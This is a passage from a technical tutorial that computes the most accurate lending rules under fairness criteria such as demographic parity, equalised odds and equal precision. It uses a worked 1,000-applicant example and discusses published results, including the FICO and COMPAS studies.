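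Averaged scores have the same distribution in both groups, so any cut-off on them satisfies demographic parity. To check the error rate independently, we can replace η with the averaged score S in the formula for the lowest possible error rate, which is the average of the smaller of η and 1 − η. The smaller of S and 1 − S is 0.14, 0.30, 0.48, 0.28 and 0.16 on the five intervals, whose lengths are 1/4, 1/12, 1/3, 1/12 and 1/4. The average weighted by length is 0.2833, which agrees with the direct count.

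### What knowing the group shares does

The group shares affect the best common rate through S, where they set the weight of each group's marginal score. In the interval from r = 1/3 to r = 2/3,

S = 0.6p_A + 0.4(1 − p_A) = 0.4 + 0.2p_A,

which is above 1/2 only if p_A is above 1/2. When A's share falls below one half, the best common rate jumps from 2/3 to 1/3. At exactly one half, S is 1/2 throughout the interval and any rate in it is optimal. No single cell has a score of 1/2, so ties of this kind can arise under demographic parity even when the unconstrained problem has only one solution.

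The next table keeps the proportions within each group fixed and changes only the shares. Errors are per 1,000 applicants.

| A's share | Best common rate | Errors with parity | Errors without | Cost of parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/4 | 284.2 | 270.8 | 13.3 |
| 0.4 | 1/3 | 295.0 | 258.3 | 36.7 |
| 0.5 | any from 1/3 to 2/3 | 295.8 | 254.2 | 41.7 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | 283.3 | 250.0 | 33.3 |
| 0.9 | 2/3 | 245.8 | 237.5 | 8.3 |

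Without the criterion, the lender would accept 1/4 of D and 2/3 of A. The best common rate always lies between these two rates, because below 1/4 both marginal scores are above 1/2, and above 2/3 both are below 1/2. When one group is much larger, the lender uses the rate that suits that group for both.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* describes how demographic parity can harm a disadvantaged group that makes up a small enough share of the population. The criterion can push the group's selection rate close to the larger group's, and many of the additional borrowers may be unable to repay. Defaults lower their credit scores, so the group can end up worse off on average than before. In the lender's solution, 100 of the 166.7 additional borrowers in group D default. Whether the group loses overall depends on how much a default harms a borrower compared with the benefit of a repaid loan,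 and the error count doesn't measure either effect.

A lender can easily have the wrong shares. Suppose it studies repayment in a sample of 400 people from A and 600 from D, deliberately including more of D to learn about the smaller group. The scores and the proportions within each group may be correct, but A's share is 0.4 in the sample and 0.6 among real applicants. If the lender uses the sample's share, it chooses r = 1/3 and accepts A's top cell, D's top cell and one sixth of D's 0.4 cell. This rule makes 296.7 errors per 1,000 real applicants, which is 13.3 more than necessary.

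The rule still satisfies demographic parity, since it accepts one third of each group whatever their sizes, so an audit of selection rates alone would not reveal the lender's mistake. Chzhen and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for their salary predictions when the employer estimates everything from data. Their bound on the difference between groups depends on the number of people sampled from each group, but not on the accuracy of the estimated group shares.

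Choosing the wrong one of the two rates adds 133.3 × |p_A − 1/2| errors per 1,000. If A's true share is 0.51 and the lender thinks it is 0.49, the rate it chooses is off by 33 percentage points, but it makes only 1.3 extra errors per 1,000. More generally, the error rate of any fixed rule changes gradually with the shares, so a small mistake about them can cause only a small loss of accuracy. Agarwal, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) extend this to malicious noise in the whole distribution, proving that the accuracy of the best randomised fair rule is robust to such noise, while that of the best deterministic fair rule is not.

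Wrong shares can also distort estimates of how much a fairness constraint reduces accuracy. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) gives the example of a medical risk model trained on data in which a minority makes up 10% of patients, for use in a region where it makes up 30%. The minority's errors then count for too little in training. In the paper's setting, a single model must serve both groups, so the wrong proportions can make it less accurate even without a fairness constraint. Adding a constraint may offset this by chance and appear to improve accuracy.

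That cannot happen to the lender, whose unconstrained rule is the same for all shares, but the lender can overestimate how many errors parity adds. The 296.7 errors at r = 1/3 are 46.7 more than the unconstrained 250, but only 33.3 of those extra errors are unavoidable. The mistake in the medical example would do no harm here, because A's share is above one half and the best rate is 2/3 whether D makes up 10% or 30% of the applicants.

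All of this assumes that only the groups' sizes change. A change in the fraction of a group that would repay has a different effect, which Asiaee and Aryan analyse in a second paper, *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026). A group's selection rate is its true positive rate times its fraction of positives, plus its false positive rate times its fraction of negatives. At r = 2/3, the lender accepts 86.3% of the people in D who would repay and 52.2% of those who would default. Suppose the fraction who would repay rises from 42.5% to 52.5%, while the mix of features among repayers and among defaulters stays the same. The same rule then accepts 70.1% of D but still 66.7% of A, so demographic parity no longer holds.

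### Tolerances and more than two classes

Agarwal and Deshpande require the selection rates to be exactly equal. They leave approximate criteria, experiments, regression and multiclass classification to future work. Zeng and colleagues have since derived the most accurate rule for any tolerance δ.

The one-variable method needs only a small change to handle a tolerance. The lender fixes the gap between the groups at δ and moves both rates up or down together. With δ = 0.1, the lender makes the fewest errors by keeping A's rate at 2/3 and lowering D's to 56.7%. This means rejecting 40 more people from D's 0.4 cell. Each rejection reduces errors by 0.2 on average, so the total falls from 283.3 to 275.3. At δ = 5/12, the lender can use the unconstrained rule, which makes 250 errors.

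More than two classes are harder to handle this way. Suppose the lender wants to predict whether each applicant will repay on time, repay late or default. Demographic parity then requires the same fraction of each group to be predicted to fall into each class, so the lender has two rates to choose instead of one. The lowest achievable error rate is still a convex function of these rates. However, no single ranking determines which people to assign to each class, so the lender can't find the best rule for given rates by working down a sorted list, though it can still find it by solving the linear programme.

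## Solving for equal error rates

Predictive equality, equal opportunity and equalised odds compare the groups' true and false positive rates. The number of errors also depends only on these rates. Write t for a group's true positive rate and u for its false positive rate. With 340 repayers and 260 defaulters in group A, and 170 and 230 in group D,

errors = 340(1 − t_A) + 260u_A + 170(1 − t_D) + 230u_D.

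The lender can therefore choose the four rates first, then look for acceptance probabilities that produce them. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, base their whole method on this change of variables. This approach only works if the lender knows which rates are achievable.

### ROC curves and the region below them

Suppose the lender starts by rejecting everyone in a group, then lowers the cut-off until it accepts everyone. Both rates rise from 0 to 100%.

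| Cells accepted | Group A: u, t | Group D: u, t |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| top cell | 7.7%, 52.9% | 8.7%, 47.1% |
| top two cells | 38.5%, 88.2% | 60.9%, 94.1% |
| all | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots u horizontally and t vertically, with straight lines joining the points. The lender reaches the points along a line by accepting only some of a cell's applicants, chosen at random.

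Each line is less steep than the one before. A cell with score η has η/(1 − η) repayers for every defaulter, or 9 in A's top cell, 1.5 in the middle and 0.25 in the bottom. Accepting one more defaulter in A raises u by 1/260, and the repayers accepted alongside raise t by η/(1 − η) × 1/340. The slope is therefore η/(1 − η) × 260/340, or 6.9, 1.1 and 0.2 for the three cells. The curve is therefore concave, meaning it never falls below a straight line joining two of its points.

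No rule can reach a point above the curve, because accepting the highest scorers first brings in the most repayers for a given number of defaulters. A lender can reach every point between the curve and the diagonal t = u. Ignoring the scores and accepting applicants at random gives a point on the diagonal, and choosing at random between two rules gives any point on the line between their points. A lender can also reach points below the diagonal by preferring low scorers, but these are never useful.

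A commercial credit score may rank people imperfectly, so its ROC curve can have dents, which the curve of a true score does not. A lender can bridge a dent by choosing at random between the cut-offs on either side of it. Hardt and colleagues therefore work with the convex hull of the curve, the smallest convex region that contains it.

### Equal false positive rates

Under predictive equality, both groups have the same u. For each value of u, the lender does best by taking the highest point on each group's curve. If T_A(u) is the height of A's curve, the errors in A are

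260u + 340(1 − T_A(u)).

Since T_A is concave, this is a convex function of u. The same holds for D, and the sum of two convex functions is convex, so the search over a single number works again.

Agarwal and Deshpande prove these two steps as their Theorems 3 and 4. By Theorem 3, the most accurate rule satisfying predictive equality accepts the top scorers in each group, up to a fraction that may differ between the groups. A rule that accepts lower scorers in their place has a lower average score among those it accepts. To accept the same number of defaulters, it must accept fewer people overall, so it turns away more repayers. By Theorem 4, the error rate of the best rule is a convex chain of straight segments, as it is under demographic parity, so the lender only needs to check the rates at which a cell ends.

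Their proof of convexity has a small gap. They write the slope on each segment as c(1 − 2S), where c is positive and S is the average score of the newly accepted people, and argue that the slope rises because S falls. But c differs between segments, so a fall in S does not guarantee a rise in the slope. Treating each group separately, as above, avoids the problem.

Raising u by one percentage point means accepting 2.6 more defaulters in A and 2.3 in D, or 4.9 in all. The lender gains if it also accepts more than 4.9 additional repayers.

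| Common false positive rate | Repayers per defaulter, A | Repayers per defaulter, D | Change in errors per percentage point | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7.7% | 9 | 4 | −27.7 | 296.9 |
| 7.7% to 8.7% | 1.5 | 4 | −8.2 | 288.7 |
| 8.7% to 38.5% | 1.5 | 0.67 | −0.5 | 272.8 |
| 38.5% to 60.9% | 0.25 | 0.67 | +2.7 | 333.7 |
| 60.9% to 100% | 0.25 | 0.11 | +4.0 | 490.0 |

The best common false positive rate is 38.5%, or 100/260, and the overall error rate is 27.28%. In group A, the lender accepts the cells with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, as it would without a fairness criterion. In group D, it accepts the 0.8 cell and 57.1% of the 0.4 cell. D's true positive rate rises from 47.1% to 73.9% but remains well below A's 88.2%.

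### Equal true positive rates

Under equal opportunity, the lender instead fixes the true positive rate t and takes the leftmost point on each curve, where the fewest defaulters get loans. Agarwal and Deshpande do not write out this case, but note that the same proof covers it. Hardt and colleagues had already observed that the cost is convex in the common true positive rate. They suggest a ternary search, which compares the cost at two rates inside the current interval and discards the part beyond the rate with the higher cost.

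Each percentage point increase in t adds 3.4 repayers from A and 1.7 from D, so raising t improves accuracy as long as each point also adds fewer than 5.1 defaulters in total.

| Common true positive rate | Defaulters per repayer, A | Defaulters per repayer, D | Change in errors per percentage point | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 47.1% | 0.11 | 0.25 | −4.3 | 307.8 |
| 47.1% to 52.9% | 0.11 | 1.5 | −2.2 | 295.0 |
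| 52.9% to 88.2% | 0.67 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 285.0 |
| 88.2% to 94.1% | 4 | 1.5 | +11.1 | 350.0 |
| 94.1% to 100% | 4 | 9 | +23.8 | 490.0 |

The best common true positive rate is 88.2% (300/340), which gives an error rate of 28.5%. Group A's decisions again stay the same, and in group D the lender accepts all of the 0.8 cell and 7/8 of the 0.4 cell. D's false positive rate rises to 54.3%, compared with 38.5% in A.

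So demographic parity, predictive equality and equal opportunity lead to nearly the same rule in this population. They differ only in the share of D's 0.4 cell that the lender accepts, which is 57.1% under predictive equality, 83.3% under demographic parity and 87.5% under equal opportunity. Each person accepted from that cell adds 0.2 errors on average, and these errors account for the whole loss of accuracy in each case.

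Equal opportunity causes a larger loss than demographic parity here, although Hardt and colleagues proposed it partly because it usually causes a smaller one. The loss is larger because almost half of D's repayers are in the 0.4 cell, where the lender has to accept three defaulters for every two repayers. To give D's repayers the same chance of acceptance as A's, the lender must accept 68.75% of D, compared with 66.7% of A, although fewer people in D would repay.

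The solutions also respond differently to group sizes, because the solution under predictive equality depends on A's share of all defaulters, and the one under equal opportunity depends on A's share of all repayers. If the proportions within each group stay fixed, the lender stops accepting A's 0.6 cell when A makes up less than 46.9% of applicants under predictive equality, and less than 52.9% under equal opportunity. With groups of equal size, the lender would therefore accept everyone in that cell under predictive equality and no one under equal opportunity, although 60% of them would repay in either case.

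### Equalised odds from yes-or-no decisions

Equalised odds requires both rates to match across the two groups, so the groups must share a single point (u, t). The four-variable programme of Hardt and colleagues finds the best such point for a lender that has kept only the decisions of its most accurate rule.

In each group, the points within reach form a quadrilateral. Two corners are (0, 0) and (1, 1), a third is the old rule's own point, and the fourth comes from reversing every decision. Write a₁ and a₀ for the probabilities of accepting people in A whom the old rule accepted and rejected, and d₁ and d₀ for the same probabilities in D. The linear programme is to

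minimise 510 − 200a₁ + 120a₀ − 60d₁ + 120d₀

subject to 15a₁ + 2a₀ = 8d₁ + 9d₀

and (5a₁ + 8a₀)/13 = (2d₁ + 21d₀)/23,

with all four probabilities between 0 and 1. The two equations make the true positive rates and the false positive rates equal.

The best point is where the upper edges of the two quadrilaterals cross, at u = 24.5% and t = 56.2%. To reach it, the lender keeps a random 63.7% of its acceptances in A. In D, it keeps all its acceptances and also accepts 17.3% of the people it had rejected. This results in 343.3 errors.

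Much of this loss comes from discarding the scores. The old decisions do not separate A's 0.9 cell from its 0.6 cell, so the lender has to turn away people from both at the same rate. In D it has to accept extra people from the 0.4 and 0.1 cells at the same rate. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove more generally that a method that uses all the features while satisfying equalised odds always does at least as well as one that adjusts the yes-or-no output of an unconstrained classifier. They add that this result does not count against adjusting the true scores, which loses nothing.

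### Equalised odds from scores

When the scores are available, each group's region is everything between its ROC curve and the diagonal. A shared point must lie in both regions. The upper edge of their intersection follows the lower curve, which is D's up to a false positive rate of 58.6% and A's after that.

At a shared point, the number of errors is 510(1 − t) + 490u. Moving along the edge reduces errors only if t rises by more than 490/510, or about 0.96, for each unit increase in u. D's curve has a slope of 5.4 along its 0.8 cell and 0.90 along its 0.4 cell, so the lender should stop where the 0.8 cell ends. The lower of two concave curves is also concave, so no point further along the edge can give fewer errors.

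| Corner of the shared region | Errors |
|---|---|
| u = 0%, t = 0% | 510.0 |
| u = 8.7%, t = 47.1% | 312.6 |
| u = 58.6%, t = 92.1% | 327.6 |
| u = 100%, t = 100% | 490.0 |

The best point is (2/23, 8/17), and the error rate is 31.26%. In group D, the lender accepts the 0.8 cell and rejects everyone else, as it would with no criterion. In group A, it must accept 160 of the 340 repayers and 22.6 of the 260 defaulters, which it does by accepting 84.1% of the 0.9 cell and 7.2% of the 0.6 cell.

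Other rules for A reach the same point. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit that implements the method of Hardt and colleagues, "pulls" the higher curve towards the diagonal by sometimes ignoring the score and deciding by a biased coin toss. Here it would ignore the scores of 15.5% of applicants in A and accept each of those applicants with probability 2/23. The lender would then accept 1.3% of A's 0.2 cell and reject 14.1% of its 0.9 cell. In an example from Fairlearn's documentation that predicts hospital readmission for diabetes patients of different races, the rule for the group with the highest curve ignores the score 44.5% of the time.

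All these rules make the same number of errors, so the lender can choose among them on other grounds. Jiang and Dobriban suggest changing as few of the original decisions as possible. By that standard, the rule using only the top two cells is best. It reverses an average of 217.4 of the 600 decisions in A, compared with 222.8 for the coin-tossing rule.

### Why continuous scores do not remove the need for chance

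In the solutions that equalise a single rate, the lender randomises only because many people share the same score. If scores varied continuously, it could place the cut-off in D exactly where the rates match. Hardt and colleagues point out that equal opportunity then needs just one fixed cut-off per group, and so does predictive equality.

Equalised odds is different because a fixed cut-off always puts a group on its own ROC curve, so both groups can share a point only where their curves cross. The curves may cross only at the two ends, where the lender accepts everyone or no one, and a rule at any other crossing may make more errors than necessary. The lender's two curves cross at u = 58.6%, but the rule there makes 15 more errors than the best one. At the best point, A's curve is above D's. To bring A down to that point, Hardt and colleagues decide at random for people between two cut-offs.

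With continuous scores, a lender could avoid random decisions by rejecting a fixed band of high scorers in A and accepting people below them. This would give the same error rates, but the rejections would be hard to explain to the people in the band.

According to Tang and Zhang, a deterministic rule satisfies equalised odds exactly when it accepts the same fraction of the positives in every group, and the same fraction of the negatives. They consider this a strong condition on the population. Among the 64 deterministic rules for the 1,000 applicants, only accepting everyone and rejecting everyone meet it, so a lender who must satisfy equalised odds without randomising makes at least 490 errors. Tang and Zhang prove that, under mild assumptions, a randomised rule can satisfy equalised odds and still be informative. Geometrically, if the scores carry some information in each group, both regions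 extend above the same diagonal, so they overlap there.

### Why group A is judged less well than its scores allow

Without a fairness criterion, 300 of A's 340 repayers get loans, compared with 160 under equalised odds. Part of this drop comes from more cautious lending, since the number of defaulters accepted in A also falls, from 100 to 22.6. But A's scores would allow the lender to accept 183.9 repayers with the same number of defaulters. So 23.9 of A's repayers lose their loans only because the lender can't identify repayers as well in D.

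Nobody in D gains from this, because the lender treats everyone there as before. All 62.6 additional errors are in group A. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that it can rarely be justified in practice. Their main example is cancer screening. If a system misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients, lowering its detection rate for white patients closes the gap but finds no additional cancers.

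They expect levelling down under equal opportunity and demographic parity too. The most accurate way to close a gap is usually to change the decisions the classifier is least sure about, in both groups, because changing those reduces accuracy the least. When they ran the introductory example from Fairlearn's documentation on census data, enforcing either criterion raised the relevant rate for women and lowered it for men. This does not happen in the lender's population because A has no cell with a score near 1/2, so even a small reduction in A's rates loses more accuracy than it saves.

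As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate that every group must reach. If the lender had to accept at least 88.2% of the repayers in each group, with no condition on defaulters, its best rule would be the equal opportunity rule, which makes 285 errors. That rule would give loans to 70 more repayers in D without taking a loan from anyone in A. It would also give loans to 105 more people in D who would default, and a minimum rate for repayers does not limit that number.

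Hardt and colleagues defend equalised odds on the grounds that it gives the lender an incentive to collect better information, because the lender bears the cost of predicting badly in one group. The example shows how strong this incentive can be. If the lender found new features that raised D's ROC curve to the level of A's, with the same number of repayers in D, it would avoid 12.3 errors with no fairness criterion, 36.5 under equal opportunity and 64.1 under equalised odds. The argument depends on the lender being able to find such features. If it can't, group A gets less accurate decisions indefinitely.

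Allowing a small gap between the groups' error rates removes much of the problem. Cruz and Hardt note that requiring exactly equal rates can leave all but one group with less accuracy than its scores allow. In their example, a tolerance of 0.05 lets every group return to its own curve. For the lender, a tolerance of 0.05 on both rates also puts both groups on their curves, and it reduces the number of errors from 312.6 to 287.1. With a tolerance of 0.1, the lender makes 276.5 errors, and everyone in A gets the same decision as under the unconstrained rule.

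### The credit score study of 2016

Hardt and colleagues tested these methods on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which they call FICO scores. The groups were Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic borrowers. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months.

At the time, lenders commonly required a score of 620 for loans at the best rates, and about 18% of people with that score defaulted on some account. The study therefore assumed a lender who breaks even at a default rate of 18%. For such a lender, accepting a defaulter costs about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as rejecting someone who would repay. The table gives the profit under each policy as a share of what the lender could earn by choosing the most profitable cut-off for each group.

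| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Race blind (the same cut-off for everyone) | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Under the race-blind policy, Black borrowers who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Demographic parity made them more likely to qualify instead. Equal opportunity removed the gap and cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity. Equalised odds cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity, because the score predicted default best for white borrowers and the lender could no longer use that extra accuracy. It also made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters in every group.

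These percentages depend on the assumptions. Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account as the outcome partly because it shows the difference between their two criteria more clearly. Default on an individual new loan was much rarer, at about 2% for people with a score of 620. The ranking of the criteria can also change. Among the lender's 1,000 applicants, demographic parity causes a smaller loss than equal opportunity, and equalised odds causes the largest.

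The study adjusted a single score and did not compare the result with other ways of building a fair classifier. Researchers later proposed many alternatives, often assuming that adjusting cut-offs afterwards must be inferior. Cruz and Hardt tested this assumption on 11,000 models, mostly trained on American census data to predict outcomes such as income and employment. On each task, they took the model with the most accurate underlying scores and adjusted its cut-offs for each group to satisfy equalised odds at various tolerances. At every tolerance, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within statistical error. Theory predicts this result when scores are close to the true probabilities. Cruz and Hardt think this condition is likely to hold for tables of census data, but they did not test it for images or text.

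## Criteria that are ratios, such as equal precision

A fairness criterion fits the linear programme if we can write it as equations or inequalities between weighted sums of the acceptance probabilities, with weights that do not depend on the rule. The quickest check is whether the rate's denominator depends on the rule. A selection rate is divided by the size of the group and a true positive rate by the number of positives in it, and the lender's decisions change neither. Precision is divided by the number of people accepted, which does depend on the lender's decisions.

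Some general results apply only to criteria that pass this test. Sharma and colleagues note that Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban characterised the optimal fair rule whenever the fairness measure is a linear function of the rule. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends such a characterisation to accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in all groups. For the 1,000 applicants, the solution is unattractive. Group D's error rate cannot fall below 27.5%, so the lender has to raise A's from 23.3% to match, for instance by rejecting 125 people from A's 0.6 cell. The lender then makes 275 errors in total, and nobody in D is better off.

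### A minimum ratio of selection rates

Some ratios pass the test once multiplied out. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a group's selection rate should be at least 0.8 times that of the group with the highest rate. The most accurate rule for the 1,000 applicants fails badly, since D's rate of 25% is only 0.375 times A's 66.7%. If A has the higher rate, the requirement is

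(d₁ + 2d₂ + d₃)/4 ≥ 0.8 × (a₁ + a₂ + a₃)/3.

A second inequality with the groups exchanged covers the opposite case.

The best rule leaves A's decisions unchanged and raises D's selection rate to 53.3% by accepting 113.3 people from D's 0.4 cell. Each acceptance adds 0.2 errors on average, which brings the total to 272.7 errors, or 27.27%. Lowering A's rate would add more errors, because rejecting one person from A's 0.6 cell adds 0.2 errors and lets the lender reject only 0.53 more people in D, which removes 0.11. The four-fifths rule adds 22.7 errors, compared with 33.3 for full demographic parity.

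### Why equal precision fails the test

Equal precision requires that people who get loans repay at the same rate in both groups. A lender can check this from its own loan records, whereas true and false positive rates also depend on whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, recount a well-known public dispute involving this criterion. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica criticised COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for American courts, because its false positive rates differed by race. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the right criteria were equal precision and its counterpart for people rated low-risk, and that COMPAS satisfied both.

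For the lender, equal precision means

(180a₁ + 120a₂ + 40a₃)/(200a₁ + 200a₂ + 200a₃) = (80d₁ + 80d₂ + 10d₃)/(100d₁ + 200d₂ + 100d₃).

Multiplying out produces terms such as a₁d₂, in which one unknown multiplies another, so the permitted rules no longer form a convex set. Suppose one rule accepts A's 0.6 cell, D's 0.8 cell and half of D's 0.4 cell, and has 60% precision in both groups. Another accepts A's 0.9 cell, half of A's 0.6 cell and D's 0.8 cell, and has 80% precision in both. If the lender tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between the rules, precision is 72% in A and 66.7% in D. The more precise rule accepts more people in A than the other rule does, and fewer in D, so it counts for more in A's average than in D's.

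### Solving for one target precision at a time

The difficulty disappears if the lender fixes the precision v in advance. A group's precision is v if the scores of the accepted people average v, which means that

Σ nᵢ(ηᵢ − v)fᵢ = 0,

where the sum runs over the group's cells. People with scores above v contribute a surplus, and it has to offset the deficit from those below. With v a known number, this is a linear equation, one for each group. For v = 0.75 the two equations simplify to

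3a₁ − 3a₂ − 11a₃ = 0 and d₁ − 14d₂ − 13d₃ = 0.

The best solution is a₁ = a₂ = d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 1/14, with the other two at 0. The lender leaves the decisions for A unchanged and accepts 14.3 people from D's 0.4 cell, which lowers D's precision from 80% to 75%. This adds 2.9 errors to the 250 made without the constraint, for an error rate of 25.29%.

To find the best target, the lender solves one programme for each v and compares the results. Each programme is simple, because a rule with precision v that accepts N people makes 510 − (2v − 1)N errors. If v is above 1/2, the lender should therefore accept as many people as the target allows, as Baumann and colleagues also prove.

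| Target precision | Accepted in A | Accepted in D | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 550.0 | 200.0 | 360.0 |
| 0.65 | 488.9 | 160.0 | 315.3 |
| 0.70 | 440.0 | 133.3 | 280.7 |
| 0.75 | 400.0 | 114.3 | 252.9 |
| 0.80 | 300.0 | 100.0 | 270.0 |

A target of 0.75 is the best of all possible targets, including those that fall between the rows of the table. If the target is above 0.80, the lender cannot accept anyone in D. The equation for D still has a solution, because rejecting everybody makes every term zero, but precision is then zero divided by zero. Jiang and Dobriban exclude such solutions by requiring the denominator to exceed a small positive number.

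Searching over v is harder than searching over a common selection rate r. Because r stood alone on one side of the equation, averaging the solutions for two rates gave a solution for the average rate, and the minimum number of errors was convex in r. But v multiplies the unknowns, so averaging the solutions for 0.6 and 0.8 need not give a solution for 0.7, and the minimum number of errors need not be convex in v. Suppose group D had 2,800 applicants instead of 400, in the same proportions. Targets of 0.75 and 0.80 would then both give 930 errors, while every target between them would give slightly more. With 3,000 applicants in D, a target of 0.80 would give 1.4 fewer errors than 0.75, but a lender who started at 0.75 and tried small steps in either direction would stay there.

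A lender can instead try a grid of targets across the whole range. Jiang and Dobriban prove that the best result over all targets is the optimum, and they use a coarse grid in practice. Their version also allows a tolerance. Each additional ratio criterion adds another target to search over, so the grid grows quickly.

### Approximate guarantees from bands

Celis and colleagues search over ranges of rates instead of single target rates. Given a minimum ratio τ of the lowest group's rate to the highest, they choose a small error ε and solve about τ/ε separate problems. The i-th problem requires every group's rate to lie between (i − 1)ε and iε/τ. These limits are fixed numbers, so even when the rate is a ratio, multiplying by its denominator gives linear inequalities. The method returns the most accurate of the solutions.

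Every rule that meets the original criterion falls into one of the bands, so if each subproblem is solved exactly, the result makes no more errors than the best such rule. The result may break the criterion slightly. Each band's lower limit is τ times its upper limit, minus ε, so the lowest rate is only guaranteed to be at least τ times the highest, minus ε.

With τ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the lender solves 100 problems. The best band is 0.75 to 0.76, and its solution has a precision of 75% in A and 76% in D. This solution makes 252.2 errors, fewer than the exact optimum of 252.9, because it uses the permitted gap of one percentage point. Handling m ratio criteria at once requires solving on the order of (1/ε)ᵐ problems, so the method suits a few criteria.

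Whether a lender meets a minimum ratio also depends on whether the rate counts repayments or defaults. Without any fairness criterion, the lender's precision, the share of its borrowers who repay, is 75% in A and 80% in D, a ratio of 0.94. The default rates are 25% and 20%, a ratio of 0.8. The lender would therefore meet a minimum ratio of 0.9 for repayments but not for defaults.

### When the best rule accepts the lowest scorers

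Under the criteria in the earlier sections, there is always an optimal rule that favors higher scores within each group, except where equalised odds forces one group below its ROC curve. Equal precision can reverse this order. Baumann and colleagues prove that, for a given target precision v, the most accurate rule accepts a group's highest scorers if v is above the group's fraction of positives, and its lowest scorers if v is below it. Accepting the lowest scorers is optimal only if v is also above the break-even score, which is 1/2 when both errors count equally. If v is below break-even, acceptances reduce accuracy on average, so the lender should accept as few people as it can.

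If a lender accepts applicants in order, starting with those most likely to repay, a group's precision never falls below its fraction of positives, which is the precision of accepting everyone. To get a lower precision, the lender must reject good applicants. It rejects the fewest people by turning away the best ones, since each of them raises precision the most.

This does not happen among the lender's 1,000 applicants, but it does in another population of 1,000, where group G has 900 people and group H has 100.

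| Cell | People | Accepted with no criterion | Accepted under equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, 0.8 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| G, 0.6 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| G, 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| H, 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| H, 0.6 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With no fairness criterion, the lender makes 325 errors, and precision is 65% in G and 75% in H. Raising G's precision to 75% would mean rejecting 533 of the 600 people in its 0.6 cell, for a total of 431.7 errors. Lowering H's precision to 65% would mean rejecting 40 people in its 0.9 cell, for a total of 357 errors. The second option is the optimum. It refuses loans to four fifths of the most reliable applicants in H while lending to everyone in H with a score of 0.6.

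Baumann and colleagues describe this problem as a violation of within-group fairness, which requires everyone a rule accepts in a group to have a higher score than everyone it rejects there. Equal precision compares only group averages, so a rule can satisfy it and still violate within-group fairness. In the example, a lender who insisted on both conditions would have to tolerate the 431.7 errors.

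Group sizes matter because they determine which group's precision can be changed at a smaller loss. In a simulation by Baumann and colleagues, a bank gains 7 from each repaid loan and loses 3 from each default, so it breaks even at a score of 0.3. About 39% of the first group and 60% of the second would repay. When the groups are equally large, the bank does best with a common precision of 60% and ordinary cut-offs. When the second group is a tenth the size of the first, the best common precision is 56%, and the bank refuses everyone in the smaller group whose score is above 0.84.

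Even ordinary cut-offs can move in an unwelcome direction. With equal group sizes, the bank raises the cut-off to 0.44 for the group less likely to repay and lowers it to 0.08 for the other. The same study also predicts reoffending from the COMPAS data, with detention as the positive decision and a heavy penalty for releasing someone who reoffends. Equal precision lowers the detention cut-off from 0.15 to 0.05 for non-Caucasian defendants and raises it to 0.27 for Caucasian defendants. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Baumann (2025) concludes that such results call the constraints themselves into question.

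A decision-maker can check for the problem beforehand. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, compare the lowest precision in any group under the unconstrained rule with the highest fraction of positives in any group. If the precision is at least as high as the fraction, every optimal rule under equal precision is a threshold rule. The original lender passes this check, since its lowest precision is 75% and the highest fraction of positives is 56.7%. The lender with groups G and H fails, since the corresponding figures are 65% and 75%. A threshold rule may still be optimal when the check fails, but Zeng and colleagues prove that none is if the group with the lower precision also makes up a large enough share of the population. They advise choosing another criterion whenever the check fails.

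Failures may be uncommon. Zeng and colleagues tested 27 attributes in more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, with men and women as the groups, and only the attribute "young" failed. In their experiments, equalising precision usually barely reduced accuracy, as in the lender's case.

### Equal precision among the accepted and the rejected

The false omission rate is the fraction of rejected people who would have repaid. Like precision, it is a ratio, and fixing a target value makes the constraint linear. A lender that equalises only this rate rejects a third of A's 0.6 cell and makes 263.3 errors. A rule satisfies sufficiency if both precision and the false omission rate are equal across groups, so that applicants who receive the same decision are equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to.

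Benger and Ligett give an exact method for this double criterion when there are finitely many scores. For each group, they plot the pairs of precision and false omission rate that some rule can achieve. These pairs form a region that is usually not convex and is bounded by line segments and arcs of hyperbolas. A fair rule needs a pair that lies in both groups' regions, and the most accurate fair rule has a pair on the edge of their overlap. The method follows that edge and solves a quadratic equation on each piece, so it doesn't need a grid.

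For the 1,000 applicants, the best pair is a precision of 77.9% and a false omission rate of 29.8%. The lender accepts everyone in both top cells, 67.5% of A's 0.6 cell and 2.8% of D's 0.4 cell, and makes 264.1 errors. Baumann and colleagues state that sufficiency leads to within-group unfairness in all but one group. Their geometry allows an exception where the edges of the two regions cross. The lender's optimum is at such a crossing, so it still favors higher scores in both groups. In the credit score and COMPAS data that Benger and Ligett analyse, the optimum is not at a crossing, and no threshold rule can produce the required decisions for white people.

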